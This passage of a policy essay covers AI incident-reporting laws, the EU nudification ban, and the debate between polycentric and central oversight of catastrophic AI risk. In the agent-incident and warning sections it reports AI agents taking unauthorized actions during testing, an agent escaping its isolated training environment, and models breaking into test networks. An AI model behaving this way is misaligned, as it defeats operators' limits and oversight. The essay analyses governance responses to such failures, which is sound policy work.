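| SB 53 | Death or injury from compromised model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | None; first summary due 1 January 2027 |
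| RAISE Act | California's definition | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | None |

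The AI Act's 2026 amendments (the Digital Omnibus) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. Until then, the incident-reporting duty in Article 73 has little to apply to. Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

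Outsiders may learn little from California's first incident summary, even once it is published. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the summary as an annual report to the legislature. The Act requires officials to combine and anonymize the incidents and leave out trade secrets, and it exempts the individual reports from public-records requests. These rules protect companies that report, but they will make it hard to trace any later change in the law to a particular failure. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the consequences of a report are unclear.

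### Duties with nothing behind them

Elsewhere, the process by which AI failures lead to better rules is usually weaker. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries where no company builds the most advanced models. It found 27 operative provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents. Of these, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of the three come from EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule for courts that use generative AI.

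Half of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own, although France and Germany are bound by the EU's. None of the twenty requires anyone to report near misses. None has created a body that combines reports from different companies, as NASA does for airlines, so the same fault in three companies' models could look like three unrelated accidents.

India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database that deliberately attaches no threat of penalty to a report, and an advisory committee on finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to disclosure. The aviation model is similar, but the FAA can still punish pilots who stay silent about a violation, so they gain something by reporting. An Indian company that faces no penalty either way has less reason to report.

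South Korea's financial guidelines call for reports in a much wider range of cases. They ask financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has occurred, or if they are concerned that one may occur. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets developers decide whether a near miss is important enough to report. But the Korean guidelines are voluntary and set no fixed deadline or penalty, though a bank might still comply because the same supervisor oversees the rest of its business. Schwab and colleagues consider the guidelines stronger than the EU code on near misses and weaker on everything else.

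### From a scandal to a ban in eleven months

In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to produce sexualized images of real women and children without their consent. The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January under an existing law, the Digital Services Act. In March, the Council and the European Parliament each added a ban on "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs, to their positions on the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators reached a deal in May, and the amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, began to apply on 2 December, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

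This failure clearly led to a rule change, and did so quickly compared with the EU's usual review cycles. But the reporting chain played almost no part. The images were public, so victims and journalists did the reporting and analysis. The speed was also partly luck. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, before the scandal, mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act, so legislators already had a bill they could use. The same amendment postponed the duties on which Article 73 depends, delaying a system for learning about other AI incidents.

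Nobody can yet tell whether the ban works. A fair test would compare how much of this material circulates before and after the ban, and account for users who switch to models they run on their own computers.

### After the agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions during testing, some of which affected outside organizations. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the breach OpenAI disclosed in July. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

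Members of Congress responded with bills, all of which remain proposals. One, reported on 23 July, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another, described in September, would set security standards for agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

In October, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. The standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing.

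Those practices address the gap in California's definition. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also define control near misses and provide channels for sharing them. They call for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, and to find the root cause of an incident and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

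Of the responses to AI failures in 2026, this guidance comes closest to regulators learning from reports. Developers disclosed a kind of failure that existing definitions did not cover, and within months officials had written a definition for it. But compliance is voluntary, and the reports go to three agencies with security duties, which are less neutral recipients than NASA. Mackenzie Arnold, policy director at the legal research institute LawAI, says voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants compulsory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents (LawAI, 2026).

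Reporting deadlines would solve only part of the problem, because they usually start when a company discovers the incident. Anthropic detected an unwanted action by its model about two months after it happened. Under California's 15-day rule, a report made two weeks after detection would still be on time. Any duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor for incidents, as companies would in a supervised trial.

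### Silence, missing totals and lawsuits

Under-reporting is the best-documented weakness of incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting reactions to vaccines is compulsory. They argue that reporting works better where companies and regulators share an interest in fixing the problem, or where the law offers reporters a safe harbor. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center also accepts reports from the public, so the state can learn of failures that a developer doesn't report. But the public cannot see failures inside a laboratory, so the state depends on the developer or its employees to report those.

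Even complete reports of AI failures would not give a failure rate without a count of total use. The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. As with Schrepel's monitoring data, heavier use could explain some of that 55% rise. Similarly, aviation reports to NASA fell by 39% in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop does not show that flying became safer.

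Reports are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. The Los Angeles airport could agree to repaint its pavement without knowing how often pilots misread it. To decide how strict a rule should be, however, regulators need the total number of uses as well as the number of failures. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK institute gave both for its own tests, reporting nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten evaluation runs, though that rate holds only for similar tests.

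Fear of liability is a harder obstacle to reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would increase the legal risk by making developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents. Such liability gives companies a strong reason to prevent incidents, but perhaps an equally strong reason not to disclose near misses.

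Legislators could adapt aviation's compromise by exempting accidental near misses from penalties if they are reported promptly, while leaving companies fully liable once somebody is hurt. They could also keep the reports out of court but let victims obtain the underlying logs. Blanket immunity would go too far, since injured people would have to bear their own losses so that others could learn from the failures.

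The remaining objection is that a scandal tends to produce rules that address only that kind of failure. The nudification ban, for example, will do nothing about a fault in triage software. A narrow ban may still be right for a well-understood harm, but it should not be mistaken for general preparedness. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and agencies would file plans for scenarios that have not happened yet, stating what would make them act and how. Drills and real incidents would then inform updates to the list of scenarios. Somebody would still have to imagine each scenario, and near-miss reports would help because they include failures that never made the news.

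## Should many bodies oversee AI, or one, if a failure could be catastrophic?

Reports of near misses help only if people then have the time and authority to act. They probably do for most AI failures but may not for a few, and people who worry about those few often want one authority that can stop a dangerous project before it starts. Supporters of polycentric oversight would rather share the work among several bodies that can each act independently. For example, a medical regulator, a state attorney general, a privacy agency and a foreign government might each be able to restrict the same chatbot.

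### The case for many overseers

Several bodies can try different rules at once. If one US state requires a physician to approve every prescription and another lets an AI renew some without prior review, as planned for Utah's pilot, officials can compare the results. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, makes this argument and adds that shared oversight resists capture, since a company that wins over one regulator still has to face the others. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which extends ideas from American federalism to AI, emphasizes the redundancy of overlapping authorities, since one may catch what another has missed. Schrepel's plan would likewise let member states, and not the Commission alone, start a revision of EU law.

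In *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility*, Taleb recommends spreading decisions across as many units as possible. His model is Switzerland, where the cantons decide many things for themselves, and he contrasts it with Soviet Russia and Baathist Iraq and Syria. This contrast is weak evidence because those countries were dictatorships as well as centralized. A more persuasive argument is that a canton that wastes money on a road harms mainly its own taxpayers, and its neighbors can avoid the same mistake. But Taleb also contrasts restaurants with banks, where each failure weakens the rest. Cantons are a good model for AI oversight only if AI failures are more like wasted road money than bank failures.

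How much extra overseers improve safety also depends on whether a developer needs approval from all of them or from any one. Suppose five reviewers each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If all five must approve, a dangerous system gets through in 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of cases. If the developer can try all five and needs only one approval, it gets through in 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But if each reviewer also wrongly rejects 20% of safe systems, requiring all five approvals lets only about a third of them through. And the mistakes would not be independent if every reviewer relied on the developer's own test results.

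### Dynamism and stasis

In 1998 the writer Virginia Postrel contrasted "dynamism", a world of constant experiment and competition, with "stasis", a regulated world that values stability and control. Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, applies the contrast to AI in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*. She calls several popular safety proposals stasist, including keeping the number of leading AI projects small, licensing the training of the most advanced models, and limiting who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities (nonproliferation). She prefers measures such as transparency, whistleblower protection and outside audits, which let many people act on what they know.

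Toner concedes that the worst risks are real, and that catastrophic misuse or a loss of control over AI would also end dynamism. But she argues that preventing these outcomes by concentrating power would be a failure too. She admits that she has no full solution.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a more practical case in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made powerful models cheap to train could defeat it. Resilience spreads defenses across society. When worms began to spread through the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and patched it faster, and governments did not ration computers. Kapoor and Narayanan would defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking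 dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. They also admit that resilience requires polycentric governance, with many decision makers working well together, and that the United States is bad at this. Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, and agencies would have to cooperate and warn hospitals, schools and power companies about new threats. They blame the government's weakness on veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades. This is awkward for their position, because shared authority tends to produce veto points. They still think it better to repair ordinary policymaking than to depend on emergency powers, but nobody knows whether the repair would come in time.

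### Risks that trial and error cannot handle

Taleb himself exempts some risks from trial and error. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues argue that nobody should take an action that may severely harm the public at large unless those who want to take it can show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this principle only to ruin, a loss so large and permanent that no later gain can make up for it, and to harm that can spread through a whole system. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would stay mostly local, but they would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed.

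Their reasoning rests on repetition. If each trial carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% risk of ruin per trial, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a risk of one in 10,000, the chance falls to about the same level after 10,000 trials. As long as the risk per trial stays fixed above zero, survival becomes less likely with each trial, regardless of the benefits of earlier ones. In the earlier convexity example, a regulator could average gains and losses over many trials, but that isn't possible here once ruin has ended the trials.

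The formula assumes that nobody learns. If people learned enough from every trial to halve the risk of the next, the risks would be 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the chance of surviving the endless series would be about 98%. Such learning is the best hope for adaptive governance in this area. But a trial with a 1% risk of ruin usually looks the same as a trial with none, so people learn very little from surviving it. They would have to learn from near misses, laboratory tests and theory instead. Taleb and colleagues point out that regulators who waited for the disaster itself would get their evidence too late to use it.

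The paper is less convincing when it treats ruin as infinitely bad, so that any chance of ruin outweighs any finite benefit. A ban can also risk ruin, for instance by blocking a technology that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. If both options risk infinite harm, the calculation gives no answer. The arithmetic of repeated trials avoids this objection because it doesn't assume that ruin is infinitely bad.

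### Why precaution might have to be central

Nothing so far requires a single authority, since fifty regulators could all be cautious, but one permissive regulator can endanger everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine countries each hold their yearly risk of causing a global catastrophe to 0.1%, and a tenth runs a risk of 5%. The total risk is about 5.9%. If the nine careful countries eliminated their share, the total would fall only to 5%. Everyone therefore faces roughly the risk that the laxest country accepts, and developers have a reason to move there.

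The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this thought furthest in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or gray, but one might be black, a technology that destroys civilization by default. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make at home, no treaty between governments would have been enough, because a few murderous people could have acted alone. Bostrom concluded that a general ability to cope with such technologies would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", a phrase Toner quotes with dismay.

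Toner replies that if black balls exist, humanity is probably finished anyway. She concedes the danger but doesn't say what to do about it. Her better reply is that many dangerous technologies are probably dark gray, meaning their outcome depends on how society handles them, and that measures designed for black balls would do great harm in a world that has none.

Kolt argues in a 2024 article that markets will not deal with catastrophic risks unaided, because AI companies race to outperform one another and don't bear the cost of harms that spread across society. He reports that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. Lawmakers also tend to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Kolt would give worst cases more weight in cost-benefit analysis. He wants a portfolio of different regulatory strategies whose failures are unlikely to coincide,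 rather than one body that decides everything.

Rapid change is a problem even for dynamism, which in Postrel's version depends on lasting commitments and on rules that people build up gradually through experience. Courts and insurers had decades to adapt to the car. If AI changes what people and companies can do every few months, a contract or a professional standard may be obsolete before anybody learns to rely on it. Slowing the most disruptive work might therefore protect experimentation in the rest of society.

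### A limit enforced through chips

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a central limit: governments would bar AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. He would allow what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties or stays under guaranteed human control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a 100,000th of the computation of GPT-4 and would be well within his limits.

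Governments would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations, more than any model had used when Aguirre wrote. They would also cap the speed at which a model runs at 10²⁰ operations per second. Reporting duties would start at much lower levels. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which applies even without fault, and executives could be personally liable. The most capable systems would need a licence, which developers could get only after demonstrating that the systems were safe.

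Aguirre accepts that a ban in one country would send developers elsewhere. The United States and China would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and then agree on verification. This is conceivable because one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Cryptographic locks built into the chips could reveal a chip's location, limit how many other chips it connects to, or stop it working unless somebody keeps renewing a licence.

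The renewal could require signatures from several authorities. If five of seven had to sign, any three could halt a system, but two could not. This arrangement would be polycentric, yet its members would enforce a single limit, which suggests that "many bodies or one" is partly a false choice. A common limit on the most dangerous work is also compatible with varied rules for less dangerous work. *The Digital Gorilla* reaches a similar division, with international coordination on existential risks and local variety in most other matters.

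### What central control could cost

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI has any equivalent of enriched uranium, the physical bottleneck that made nuclear nonproliferation partly enforceable. Aguirre thinks advanced chips are the equivalent. He is right about training, because few companies can make the chips that the largest models require. But a finished model is a file that anyone with a copy can pass on, so Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the stage after training.

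Open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, were only months behind the best closed ones when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote. Restricting access to a new capability therefore delays its spread by months, which they would use to strengthen defenses. This is a strong argument against nonproliferation but a weaker one against a global cap on training. If the leading developers stop at the cap, followers can catch up but cannot go much further without the same chips.

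The cap would become less effective over time. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to drop almost a hundredfold in five years, from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁵ operations, a level at which he currently proposes only reporting. Regulators would have to supervise smaller and smaller computing clusters, making the scheme steadily more intrusive.

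Governments have overreached before. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. It later backed down, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that AI controls would similarly expand from chips to open models and then to research, and they ask supporters of controls to say in advance where they would stop. Aguirre partly does this by proposing numerical caps and limiting oversight to a few large companies, but he also wants strong restrictions on what developers may release publicly. He acknowledges in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* that decentralization and safety are in tension.

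A central rule-maker also makes mistakes, and its mistakes affect everyone. The paper that defends precaution also expresses skepticism of planners, and describes an attempt to modernize air traffic control that cost $3–6 billion before officials abandoned it. A central body is therefore easier to defend if its job is to forbid a few clearly defined things than if it has to direct a whole industry. Wrongly forbidding a safe system usually does less harm than permitting a ruinous one, because officials can lift the ban later. That would not hold if the authority used its surveillance powers to make itself permanent. A dictatorship that nobody could remove would also be ruinous, so the precautionary principle applies to the controller as well as the technology.

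### Would a catastrophe stay local and give warning?

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Kapoor and Narayanan picture an attack that has to pass through many separate systems, such as a DNA supplier and a hospital network, each with its own defenses. Taleb and colleagues picture a connected world without such barriers. A bad setting in one hospital's triage software fits the first picture, while a hidden flaw in a model used by thousands of hospitals fits the second.

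AI failures have given some warning. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment used to train it. Reports of such near misses could give other developers and regulators the same chance to react. But the 2008 financial crisis followed two decades of unusually calm economic data, which misled people who judged the risk from past experience. Some kinds of AI failure may also give no warning before a disaster.

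Response time may be the weakest point in the case for relying on adaptation. In April 2026 an AI model first beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network, unaided, in every completed run. Those runs had safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Even the EU's unusually quick ban on nudification apps took longer than the eight months between April and December.

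### Acting before the first catastrophe

Several recent proposals combine adaptation with some precaution. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default and separate treatment for extreme risks. Before any catastrophe, regulators would specify which extreme outcomes they fear and work through scenarios for each. They would also plan for companies that evade the rules and for harm they fail to prevent. Scenarios make disasters easier to imagine, but someone still needs the power to stop a project that is heading for one.

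Bullock (2026) describes a strategy that he and Christoph Winter call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid restrictive rules for now and build the capacity to impose good ones later. They would protect whistleblowers, require companies to report on risks, hire technical experts and encourage laboratories to improve their security. Bullock expects people already convinced of the danger to find the plan too weak, and libertarians to fear that an agency with the power to intervene will find reasons to use it. He admits he can't rule out abuse.

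Deciding when to use the new capacity is a harder problem. A legislature that waits for clear proof of danger could act too late to prevent the harm. Reporting and expertise would shorten the delay, but for catastrophic risks governments would also need to decide in advance what evidence triggers a restriction and who may impose it.

OpenAI proposed a trigger of this kind in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for this purpose. One advantage over Aguirre's computing cap is that perplexity falls when a company finds a way to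 train a better model with the same amount of computation.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* followed on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing a limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

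Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that the perplexity measure misses much of what makes models capable. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on the first stage would push companies to put more effort into the second, where perplexity would not register the gains. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game.

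Outside inspectors could make cheating harder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give evaluators from several independent organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. In this polycentric arrangement, several bodies would check a common limit, and they could start before anything has gone badly wrong. But each company has to consent, and a developer that refused could exceed the limit while its more careful rivals held back.
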